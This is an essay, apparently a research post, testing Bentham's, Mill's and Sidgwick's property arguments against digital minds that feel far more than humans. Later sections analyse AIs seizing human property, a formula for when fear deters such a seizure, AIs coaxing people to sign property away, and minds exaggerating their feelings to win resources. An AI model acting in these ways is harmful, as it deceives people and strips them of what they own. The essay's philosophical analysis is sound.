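*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people from February and March 2025. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

For one question, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital welfare would belong, ten years later, to digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, the mean was 23.1 per cent, and the most common answer was zero.

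The sceptics thought ten years was too short, companies would have little commercial reason to build such minds, and capacity for welfare might grow more slowly than computing power. Some doubted that "1,000 times" a human's capacity meant anything. Others saw no reason for a limit near the human level, and suggested that people's capacity may already exceed that of insects by a similar factor.

Few of these minds would be needed to make up a small share of total welfare. If one digital mind in 1,000 had 1,000 times human capacity and the rest had ordinary human capacity, the high-capacity minds would account for half of the total capacity. For a share of 7.5 per cent, one in about 12,000 would be enough. So even the median forecast is compatible with a considerable number of them if the population is large.

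The participants expected a large population of digital minds. Their median estimate was that these minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, and of a trillion within ten. They therefore thought large numbers of digital minds were a more likely source of welfare than a few extraordinary ones.

All these figures are guesses about something unprecedented, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The question was also about welfare capacity, not how efficiently a mind turns resources into welfare. A mind that has 1,000 times a person's capacity and costs 1,000 times as much to run gains no more welfare per pound than a person does, so it is not a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense.

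### Where Bentham's premise fails

Bentham supposed that everyone has the same capacity for happiness, since nobody could show otherwise. In the 1789 essay that Guidi discusses, Bentham wrote that each person has an equal right to all the happiness his nature is capable of. If people's capacities differ, this equal right entitles them to unequal amounts of happiness.

When two parties have equal fortunes, Bentham favoured the present holder. Suppose each has £1,000, and £100 passes from the owner to a digital mind that gets 1,000 times as much happiness as a person from any given income. On the illustrative curve, the owner still loses 0.0153 units, but the digital mind gains 13.8, where a human would have gained 0.0138.

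Bentham's claims about loss require losses to weigh about 2.4 times as much as the curve alone implies. To block this transfer, the owner's loss would have to weigh about 900 times as much. The pain of disappointment, attachment to the thing and any general tendency to feel grief more strongly than pleasure would have to account for the whole difference, and nothing Bentham wrote suggests that they are nearly that large.

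Bentham's argument for equality fails as well. Among humans, an extra pound adds less happiness the richer a person is, which favours giving it to the poor. With digital minds, only a huge difference in wealth would outweigh the difference in sensitivity. A digital mind with £8,000 a year would gain more from an extra pound than a labourer with £20 a year would lose by giving it up, even if the labourer's loss were weighted 2.4 times. Bentham's reasoning would then support taxing the poor to benefit the rich.

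The disappointment-preventing principle protects owners less than it seems to. It gives a contested thing to whoever would be most disappointed to go without it, and a digital mind that has never thought about the £100 would not be disappointed at all. But suppose the mind is a thousand times as sensitive as the owner and had counted on the money a hundredth as firmly. If disappointment is proportional to both expectation and sensitivity, the mind would be ten times as disappointed as the owner. The principle itself would then give it the money, without any need for the exception for greater happiness. The mind's builder could also have given it the expectation. Mill and Sidgwick have a better defence against this, since both gave most weight to expectations that other people had encouraged or thought reasonable.

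### How much alarm would be enough

Bentham's main objection to levelling was the alarm it causes among owners who have lost nothing, and this alarm can still outweigh the benefit of a single transfer. A net gain of 13.8 units is cancelled if about 13,800 people each lose 0.001 units through fear for their own property. For someone with £1,000 a year, a loss of 0.001 units is about as bad as losing £7 of that income.

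The result changes if the state makes the transfer a general policy. Suppose every owner has £1,000 and gives up £100, and each £100 goes to a different digital mind that also has £1,000. Each transfer produces a gain of 13.8 units, about eight times the total happiness of a person with £1,000, which is 1.67 units. Even if the alarm destroyed all of every owner's happiness, the policy would still increase the total.

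The argument from alarm fails here because fear in a fixed population has a limit, while the total gain grows with every transfer. The fear of thousands of onlookers can outweigh one beneficiary's gain from a single taking, but when everyone is a victim, there are as many beneficiaries as frightened people.

A large population of super-beneficiaries can justify taking property from everybody. A single one can do so only if its returns don't flatten, which might happen if it spent the money on running faster. If 100,000 owners each gave £100 to one digital mind whose welfare curve had the same shape as a human's, it would gain about 1,333 units, while the owners would lose 1,525 in total, before counting any disappointment or alarm.

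The collapse of the motive to work is a more serious obstacle than alarm. If one year's levy led the owners to stop working and starve, each digital mind would gain 13.8 units once, while each owner would lose 1.67 units for every year he would otherwise have lived. After a little over eight years, the loss would exceed the gain. The digital minds would also lose whatever the owners would have produced for them. But if machines produced everything, the levy could continue whether or not people worked, and this obstacle would disappear.

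Shulman and Bostrom also assume that everyone complies perfectly when they conclude that a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish if it was no longer useful to them.

Digital owners may also fear losing their property. If the law moves property to whoever can enjoy it most, an older digital mind has reason to fear a newer and more efficient one. Fourteen digital owners, each 1,000 times as sensitive as a person, could suffer as much from mild alarm as 14,000 people. That suffering would outweigh the benefit of a single transfer.

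These calculations assume, among other things, that nobody's happiness can fall below zero. But Bentham counted pain as well as pleasure, and a terrified owner might be worse off than if he felt nothing. Even so, the average owner would have to fall to about −12 units, roughly seven times as far below zero as he started above it, to cancel the gain from the general policy.

Another assumption is that the legislator knows the digital mind's capacity is real. If there is only some chance that the mind feels anything, its expected gain shrinks in proportion. If the owner's loss is weighted 2.4 times and there is no alarm, a chance of about 0.3 per cent is still enough to favour the transfer, but with 5 units of alarm the chance must be more than a third.

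### When the benefit is felt

Bentham's case for compensating the holders of useless posts relied on the claim that taxpayers would not notice their tiny savings. That claim does not help an office-holder against a super-beneficiary, whose gain is concentrated and intense and so cannot be called "a benefit not felt". Suppose the state takes a £200 salary from a man with £210 a year and gives it to one digital mind that has £1,000. With his loss weighted 2.4 times, he loses 1.06 units, while the digital mind gains 26.4.

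The same reasoning can even count against owners, since Bentham thought that comfortable people would not feel the loss of a small enough sum. If the state takes a penny a year from each of 240,000 people who have £1,000, it collects £1,000. Giving this to a digital mind that already has £1,000 adds about 100 units of happiness. On Bentham's assumption, the contributors feel nothing. Even if their losses do add up, as Thompson insisted, they total about 0.14 units.

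### Whether anyone can compare such minds

All of this assumes that we can put a person's happiness and a digital mind's on the same scale. The economist William Stanley Jevons doubted that we could do this even for two people. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart 2016) quotes an 1871 passage in which he wrote that one mind's susceptibility might be "a thousand times greater" than another's. He thought that if it were greater in the same ratio in all directions, nobody could ever discover the difference.

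A simple purchase illustrates Jevons's point. Suppose Anne would pay £2 to avoid an hour of cold. A digital mind that felt everything 1,000 times as strongly would also pay £2, because warmth and anything else the money could buy would both matter 1,000 times as much to it as to Anne. The two would also accept the same gambles. Their choices show what each prefers, but not how strongly either feels.

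Guidi reports that Bentham listed a person's expression, gestures and conduct as indirect signs of feeling, and considered what people say about themselves less useful and more deceptive. A digital mind may have no face or body, so we might have to rely mainly on what it says, and its makers can train it to say almost anything. It would also have a motive to exaggerate its feelings if its reports determined how much it received.

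With a digital mind, though, engineers can look inside and change one part at a time. A reader who replied to Mathers suggested starting with two identical brains, whose experiences should be equally strong if they are in the same state. If one brain's pain-causing neurons are then made more sensitive and nothing else changes, that brain probably suffers more from the same injury. A long enough series of such changes might connect a copy of a human brain to a super-beneficiary. But this method shows only which of two minds feels more, not whether the difference is twofold or a thousandfold. If some changes strengthen a feeling while others weaken it, even which mind feels more may be unclear.

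The forum post *increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* draws the moderate conclusion from such cases that reasonable comparisons have fairly tight bounds when two minds produce their feelings in similar ways, and wider bounds, or none, as the minds become less alike. On this view, the claim of a digital copy of a human brain would be much easier to assess than that of a mind with an entirely different structure.

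Running faster would make a digital mind a super-beneficiary only if more subjective time means more well-being, and *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) notes that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has questioned whether it does. Speed might seem the safest route to that status because a fast copy of a human brain could have familiar feelings, just more of them in a year. But if a year of happiness is worth the same however many thoughts a mind fits into it, running faster doesn't increase well-being.

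Mathers raises the more radical doubt that every mind capable of pleasure may have the same maximum intensity of pleasure. He thinks this follows from one of the best ways to make sense of comparisons between minds. A digital mind might then be at that maximum more often than a person, but could never exceed it. A reader replied that one person's worst suffering may be 20 times as intense as his greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, so no scale could give both people the same maximum pleasure and the same maximum suffering. Mathers conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of his proposal.

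Human owners are much safer if there is some limit to how happy any mind can be. Suppose the limit is 2 units, the top of the illustrative scale, and a digital mind with £1,000 has 1.67 units, as a person would. Another £100 could then add at most 0.33 units. That is still about 22 times the owner's plain loss, but much less than all his happiness, so alarm could in principle outweigh it even if every owner had to pay. The alarm would have to be as bad as losing nearly nine-tenths of one's income.

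These doubts don't show that people feel as strongly as digital minds would. If comparison is impossible, a utilitarian cannot say whether the transfer increases or reduces happiness. Bentham avoided this problem among humans by assuming that everyone is alike, because no other assumption came closer to the truth. That is far less obviously the best assumption about a mind that someone has designed to enjoy things more.

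### Hong's alternative to adding up happiness

Hong accepts for the sake of argument that super-beneficiaries exist and that we can be certain they do. He then asks whether a theory that values only well-being can avoid giving them everything. Suppose the resources that support one happy person could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that person's well-being. Each such exchange would raise total well-being, even if the exchanges continued until no humans remained.

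Giving priority to the worse off does not prevent this. One common method is to add up the square roots of people's well-being, so further gains to someone already very happy count for less. If a person contributes 1 unit to this sum, ten super-beneficiaries with 100 times his well-being contribute 10 each, or 100 together, so the exchange still looks like a great improvement.

Hong proposes to apply the square root, or another function that flattens, to the total well-being of each group instead. He calls this group prioritarianism. Let x be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries, who produce 1,000 times as much well-being from the same amount. The best division makes

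√x + √(1000y)

as large as possible, with x + y = 100. At that point, moving a little more either way makes no difference, which requires y to be 1,000 times x. Humans therefore receive about 0.1 per cent. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share falls to about 0.01 per cent.

If a logarithm replaces the square root, each group gets half. A thousandfold advantage in efficiency only adds a constant to the logarithm of the group's well-being, so it doesn't affect the best division. Humanity therefore receives a thousandth of the world's resources under the square root and half under the logarithm. Hong uses the square root because it is simple, and he leaves the choice of function open.

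The result also depends on how one counts groups. With the logarithm, humans would get a tenth if digital minds formed nine separate groups. Hong suggests that a distinction between groups matters when it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries would. But digital minds might differ from one another just as much. He also admits that his view can favour adding one moderately happy member to a small royal family over doubling the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

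Bentham could not have accepted group prioritarianism, because he valued happiness by its amount, whoever felt it. It also does not protect what he wanted to protect, which was each owner's claim to what he has. It gives humanity a claim to some part of the world's resources, but the state could take one person's farm and give it to another person without changing humanity's share.

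## What protection human owners keep

An owner who wants to keep his farm therefore needs an argument about owners, and Bentham gave several that do not assume that everyone feels alike.

### What a claimant has to prove

Bentham's disappointment-preventing principle protects an owner's claim unless someone proves that overriding it would produce greater happiness. A digital mind that wants £100 of a man's income would have to show that it can feel, and that its gain would outweigh both his loss and the alarm caused among other owners.

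In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) thought it unclear whether the AIs of the time were conscious to any degree. That doubt may not protect owners, because Bentham's exception takes account of probability. If a mind is 1,000 times as sensitive as the owner, even a 0.3 per cent chance that it feels anything can be enough for the exception to apply. The claimant needs good evidence for that small chance, which is much easier to provide than proof of consciousness. A digital copy of a human brain might be able to provide it, since Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate copy would be conscious. The owner keeps his money if nobody can tell whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, which may be the case for a mind of unfamiliar design.

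Thompson's worry that measurements of feeling would soon be out of date matters less for software. Once one digital mind proves what it can feel, every exact copy can rely on the same proof. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience. The burden of proof might therefore protect owners for decades, then fail for all of them at once.

AIs might also help to supply the proof. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could one day settle factual disputes neutrally, though people would find it hard to check that an AI was honest. The AI would also have a stake in this subject, so a legislature could reasonably reject its finding unless people could check the reasoning themselves.

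### Minds that nobody has built

A mind that does not exist has no expectations, so refusing it £100 disappoints nobody. When Bentham defended office-holders in the *Civil Code*, he asked whether anyone could be so absurd as to love posterity better than the present generation and torment the living for people "who may never be born".

The chance that a future mind will never exist is a weak reason to discount its happiness when an engineer can build it next week. Delay also gives the owner little protection. Suppose the state takes £100 from a man with £1,000 a year and keeps it for a digital mind 1,000 times as sensitive as he is, which will also have £1,000. Even if the money earns no interest and Bentham's illustrative discount of 5 per cent a year applies, the transfer does more good than harm as long as someone builds the mind within about 119 years. This calculation includes the owner's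 disappointment but not other people's alarm.

The other possible reason is that only the happiness of existing people matters. Philosophers call such views person-affecting, and Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Strict versions give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject them. Shulman and Bostrom think a weaker version, which gives existing people some extra weight, may have wider appeal. Bentham could not easily accept even that, because he valued happiness by its amount.

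He did have another argument for favouring existing people. In the *Pannomial Fragments*, Bentham imagined a legislator who has given 10,000 people just enough to live on and has the same amount left over. The legislator can use it to bring another 10,000 people into existence at the same level, or divide it among the people already there. Bentham claimed that dividing it would add more happiness.

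His own figures contradict this. If wealth can at most double the happiness of someone on the minimum, making the first 10,000 people richer could never add more happiness than a second 10,000 people would enjoy. On the illustrative curve, doubling everyone's income would add about 1,000 units of happiness, while the new people would add 10,000.

Bentham's reason for keeping a surplus was that people with nothing to spare may die after any accident, whereas a surplus can keep them alive. Suppose the harvest halves in the twentieth year. Of 20,000 people on the minimum, half starve, while 10,000 people with twice the minimum all survive. By then each of the 10,000 extra people has had 20 units of happiness, and the surplus would have given each of the original people only about 2. So keeping the surplus is better only if starvation is bad enough to cancel about 18 years of happiness at the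 minimum. Bentham described starvation as a lingering death and may have thought it was that bad, but he did not argue for this.

Digital minds need a reserve against disasters less than people do, because engineers can save them, switch them off when power runs short and restart them later. Humans can't be paused during a famine, and they would be in more danger if they lived among minds that multiplied until there was nothing to spare. Bentham's reason therefore supports a human reserve against famine and other disasters, but it gives little support to a landowner who already has far more than any disaster could require.

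These arguments stop applying once somebody builds the mind. Shulman and Bostrom report that the philosopher Nicholas Agar saw this as a reason not to create beings whose claims would override everyone else's. Bentham's proposal to stop monasteries admitting new members suggests the same policy. A law against building super-beneficiaries would disappoint only the people who had planned to build them, whom the state could compensate. But the law would also prevent all the happiness those minds would have had, which a utilitarian who counts future people must regard as an enormous loss.

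### Digital minds as owners

Once a digital mind exists, it can form expectations too. Suppose one earns £1,000 a year as a translator, and the state proposes to take £100 and give £1 to each of 100 labourers who have £10 a year. Bentham's rule lets the mind keep its income unless someone proves that the labourers would gain more than it would lose. If the mind is 1,000 times as sensitive as a person, it would lose about 37 units, including disappointment, while the labourers would gain 1.4 in total. The principle would then protect a rich digital owner against poor humans far more strongly than it protects a rich human.

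Fast minds would also come to rely on their property quickly. Mill thought a generation of possession should usually settle who owns a thing. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would live through thirty years in eleven days, so the courts would have to decide whether to measure possession in human time or the mind's time.

Bostrom and Shulman see a related danger for human owners. Wars and confiscations might keep happening at their usual intervals, but in the subjective time of digital minds. If those minds ran a thousand times faster than human ones, one revolution every hundred subjective years would mean 800 in an eighty-year human life. People would need far more stable institutions than any that have existed so far.

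Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that if, to protect the public, society restricts misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what their makers intended, it may owe them compensation. Society could save copies of these AIs and pay them after the danger had passed. This resembles Bentham's demand for compensation in every reform. Bostrom and Shulman would also compensate aligned AIs for the benefits those AIs bring. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that an AI that fully shared its makers' aims would have nothing of its own to spend the money on. Bentham could accept both the proposal and the objection, because whether to pay a given mind would depend on whether it had wishes that payment could satisfy.

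### Expectations made to order

The same comment describes AIs that a political campaign trains to persuade voters, and that keep arguing for their candidate after he has lost. They were trained for nothing else, so losing their social media accounts might feel to them the way losing breathable air feels to a person, which would mean that whoever trains a mind can determine what hurts it.

A dishonest company could use Bentham's rule to win property. Suppose it builds a mind that is certain it will receive a particular farm and will suffer terribly if it does not. If the rule is taken literally, the mind gets the farm. Bentham would have to invoke the exception, because if such claims succeeded, companies would keep building such minds and no owner could plan. The mind would still suffer, so the law should make the company either correct the mind's belief or compensate it.

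Mill and Sidgwick can reject the claim more directly, since the farmer did nothing to encourage the expectation and other people would not think it reasonable. But Sidgwick's test could fail if the company copied its mind a billion times. If most of the population then expected to receive human farms and thought this reasonable, the expectation would be normal, and only a separate standard, such as utility, could show that the law should not protect it.

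Builders could also give digital minds modest expectations. Shulman and Bostrom consider designing new minds to support human property rights, so that they would willingly keep to the arrangement. They recognise that many people would object to altering children's genes to shape their wishes in this way, but they note two differences. Parents can leave their children's genes alone, while a programmer may have to give a mind some preferences. A digital mind also might not have other desires that the engineered ones would suppress. In their later *Propositions*, however, they warn that engineered consent is a poor safeguard, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited class.

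Digital minds that expect nothing would give human owners only limited protection. Such a mind is not disappointed when people keep their land, so Bentham's rule favours the people. But if the mind would still enjoy the land 1,000 times as much as they do, anyone who can prove this may invoke the exception to that rule on its behalf. To prevent that, builders would have to make minds that gain little from extra resources, which is harder than making minds that never ask for them.

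### A mind that cannot pay for its power

Shulman and Bostrom expect that companies may often erase "obsolete" minds to run newer ones on the same hardware. A mature mind capable of living for centuries might then survive for only a short time. They think this could give it an especially strong claim to the resources it needs to keep living. Its position would be much like that of Bentham's destitute man.

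Bentham upheld the destitute man's claim by comparing pains, but erasing a mind may be painless. If the mind does not know what is coming, it loses only its future happiness, and a replacement may enjoy just as much on the same hardware. If it does know, it may be terrified. Either way, storing a mind should cost much less than running it. The state could therefore begin by storing minds that would otherwise be lost, though this would be of little use to them if nobody ever restarted them.

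Relief becomes much harder to afford when claimants can multiply. Suppose a state pays each of its million citizens £10 a year, Bentham's minimum income. If nine million digital minds qualify for the same payment and the budget stays at £10 million, everyone gets £1 and the humans starve. The humans would do no better if the state divided the money to do the most good, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, this could mean choosing a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human.

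They would therefore consider limiting reproduction, arguing that most societies would probably restrict births if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. The state might issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to post a bond large enough to support the child. If a digital mind costs £1 a year to run and interest is 5 per cent, a £20 bond would support it for ever. Landowners would then have to support only the minds whose creators had evaded the law or whose bonds had failed, so relief would again have the limit that Bentham relied on.

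Bostrom and Shulman add that the law might restrict the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. Letting these copies die would be much harder to justify, because on Bentham's theory their suffering counts however they came to exist.

### Paying owners for what they lose

Bentham wanted every reform to compensate owners in full. This rule blocks a simple transfer of money from a human owner to a digital mind, however much happiness the digital mind would gain, because the owner has to be compensated in money. A digital mind that received £100 would have to hand all of it back.

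Compensation becomes affordable when property produces more under a new owner. Suppose a farm earns £100 a year and the land would earn £500 as a site for computers. At 5 per cent interest, it is worth £2,000 as a farm and £10,000 as a site. The computers' owners could pay the farmer £2,500, which allows something for his attachment to the place, and still be £7,500 better off. Usually they would simply buy the farm. A legal decision is needed only if the farmer refuses every offer. If the law then forces a sale, it protects the value of his property but not his possession of that particular farm. Even this protection is limited, because if computers later cover most of the farmland, £2,500 may no longer buy the food he used to grow.

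Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts would improve economic outcomes. It cites economists' estimates that AI workers could speed up progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution.

Shulman and Bostrom assume that digital minds will make the world far richer. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Judged by total happiness, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be at least 90 per cent as desirable, from an ordinary human point of view, as humans keeping everything, because the world would be so rich.

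If humans own nearly everything today, total wealth would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it was worth as much as they have now. With millionfold growth, they would be 100 times as rich as they are now. The 90 per cent figure also depends on how soon extra wealth stops adding to happiness. Suppose a person would have £10,000 a year under the compromise and £100 million if humans kept everything. If happiness can never rise above 2 units, the limit in Bentham's figures, the two outcomes are practically equal. If the illustrative curve keeps rising beyond £10,000, the person has 2 units under the compromise and 3.33 if humans keep everything, so the compromise is only 60 per cent as good.

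Bentham's theory does not secure the human share, because super-beneficiaries could probably get more happiness from the last 0.01 per cent of resources than all of humanity does. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality, and partly as a way to avoid conflict. A utilitarian who was certain of his theory could still accept the second reason, because a war could easily destroy more than 0.01 per cent of the world's resources.

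In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humans, and say the case for each is weaker than for the one before. Every human should have at least a fantastically good life. Each should also have a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people is 0.0008 per cent of the total, or about a twelfth of the human share under the compromise. The humans alive at the time should also together control a significant part of all natural resources and wealth, perhaps 10 per cent, spread widely among them.

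These proposals protect people because they are human, whether or not they own anything now. Suppose wealth grows a millionfold and everyone receives an equal part of humanity's 0.01 per cent share. A man who now has 1,000 times the average wealth would be left with a tenth of his present fortune. Bentham would have wanted the state to compensate him. The state could easily do so, because restoring every present owner's wealth in full would take only 1 per cent of humanity's share.

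### Whether digital minds would respect human property

Nobody yet knows how to make such a bargain binding. According to the comment on the *Propositions*, 0.01 per cent of the resources within humanity's reach would be a very good deal, even if the other side only wanted to make paperclips, and it would be good to have some way to be sure of getting it.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would have their own reasons to leave human property alone if the law also protected AI property. His argument is close to Bentham's claim about alarm. The other American states could take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, but then every owner would wonder who was next. If AIs seized everything that humans own, each AI would have to worry about its own property. Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land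 and factories. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 48), he says that industrial output then fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause.

A simple calculation shows when this fear would be enough to deter a seizure. Suppose humans own a share h of all property, and the AIs would divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's holdings would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also created a chance p that an AI would later lose everything, it would gain on average only if

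(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1

which means that p must be smaller than h. If humans own half of everything, a seizure pays unless the risk is at least 50 per cent. If they own 0.01 per cent, a risk of one in 10,000 is enough to deter it. On this argument, human property is safest when it is a tiny part of the whole.

In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that the AIs could choose to take property only from those who produce nothing, so AIs that were still working would have no reason to fear for theirs. Assadi replied that each AI can expect newer ones to make it obsolete, and that it would then depend on its savings as humans do. Filan pointed out that this requires AI progress to continue, and that engineers might be able to upgrade old AIs. Assadi asked why, in that case, they could not upgrade people too.

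Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can act together perfectly, or if a single AI overtakes everyone else and so has nobody to fear. He puts the chance of the kind of rapid self-improvement that might produce such an AI at 5 to 10 per cent. He considers the British conquest of Tasmania, where two very unequal societies met suddenly, the clearest case of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. He therefore thinks humans will be safer if AIs enter the economy gradually and come to depend on its laws.

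Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property and contract rights, for the sake of human safety. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will still want to buy human labour. Assadi intends his own proposal to work even when people live only off what they own.

*On Owning Galaxies* argues that human property will not survive because property always depends on power, as when the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold. AIs might respect one another's property but not humans', or might get people to sign their property away. The essay also holds that even an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. A reader replied that future AIs may follow the rules their makers give them, and that the companies and politicians who set those rules would want to keep the present order.

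The possibility of excluding humans is a serious problem for Assadi. A rule that protected only AIs would have an obvious stopping point, so it might cause AIs little alarm. However, the essay's claim about the distribution of wealth goes too far. An AI that cared about people would have at least Bentham's reason to protect what they own, which is that losing what they have built their lives around hurts them. But this reason is much weaker for wealth that people do not have yet.

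### Galaxies and future growth

Owners can fall behind in a growing economy without losing any property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that people could keep living off an AI economy's output, even if they owned all the capital at the start. It compares them to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their share of wealth and influence but still live alongside AIs. A landowner who keeps his £1,000 a year while everyone else grows richer has lost no income. But Bentham included power and rank among the things that security protects, so people who count on governing themselves could suffer a loss even if their incomes were safe.

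Most future wealth may come from things that nobody owns today. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the great majority of resources, even in the Solar System, lie in outer space, where existing property arrangements offer no stable framework. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think that if machines take over all work, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will probably control the galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* reports a related argument that if AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone will earn the same return and present inequalities will last forever. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone would respect private property on the scale of galaxies, and adds that AIs allowed to own capital would end up controlling all of it.

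Under Mill's test, these investors have no right to a galaxy. Nobody made it, so anyone who claims it would have to show that their exclusive ownership does positive good. If nobody would build the ships without some prospect of owning what they reach, that would be a reason to reward the builders, as Mill would reward a man who drains a bog, but not a reason to give galaxies to the descendants of people who bought shares in an AI company.

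Mill would, however, protect what the shares are worth today. Suppose a share pays £10 a year, buyers want a return of 5 per cent, and they expect the payment to grow by 4 per cent a year. By the formula for the price of land, the share is worth £1,000. If AI makes the payment grow by 30 per cent a year, it will be about £1,900 after twenty years, rather than the £22 buyers expected. A tax on the difference would take only growth they had not paid for. Real buyers may already have paid something for a small chance of enormous growth, and such a tax would disappoint them. To address this, the state could offer to buy the shares at their market price on the day the law passed, as Mill proposed for landlords.

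Sidgwick would ask what people in the investor's position normally expect, and whether others think that expectation is reasonable. A retired teacher counts on her pension, and nearly everyone thinks she is entitled to do so. Hardly anyone has made plans that depend on owning a star. But if people traded claims to asteroids for thirty years with the law's approval, the owners would come to rely on those claims, as the millers relied on their tax exemption. A legislature that wants to share such resources with digital minds, or among people who own nothing, will disappoint far fewer people if it announces the rule before that trade begins.
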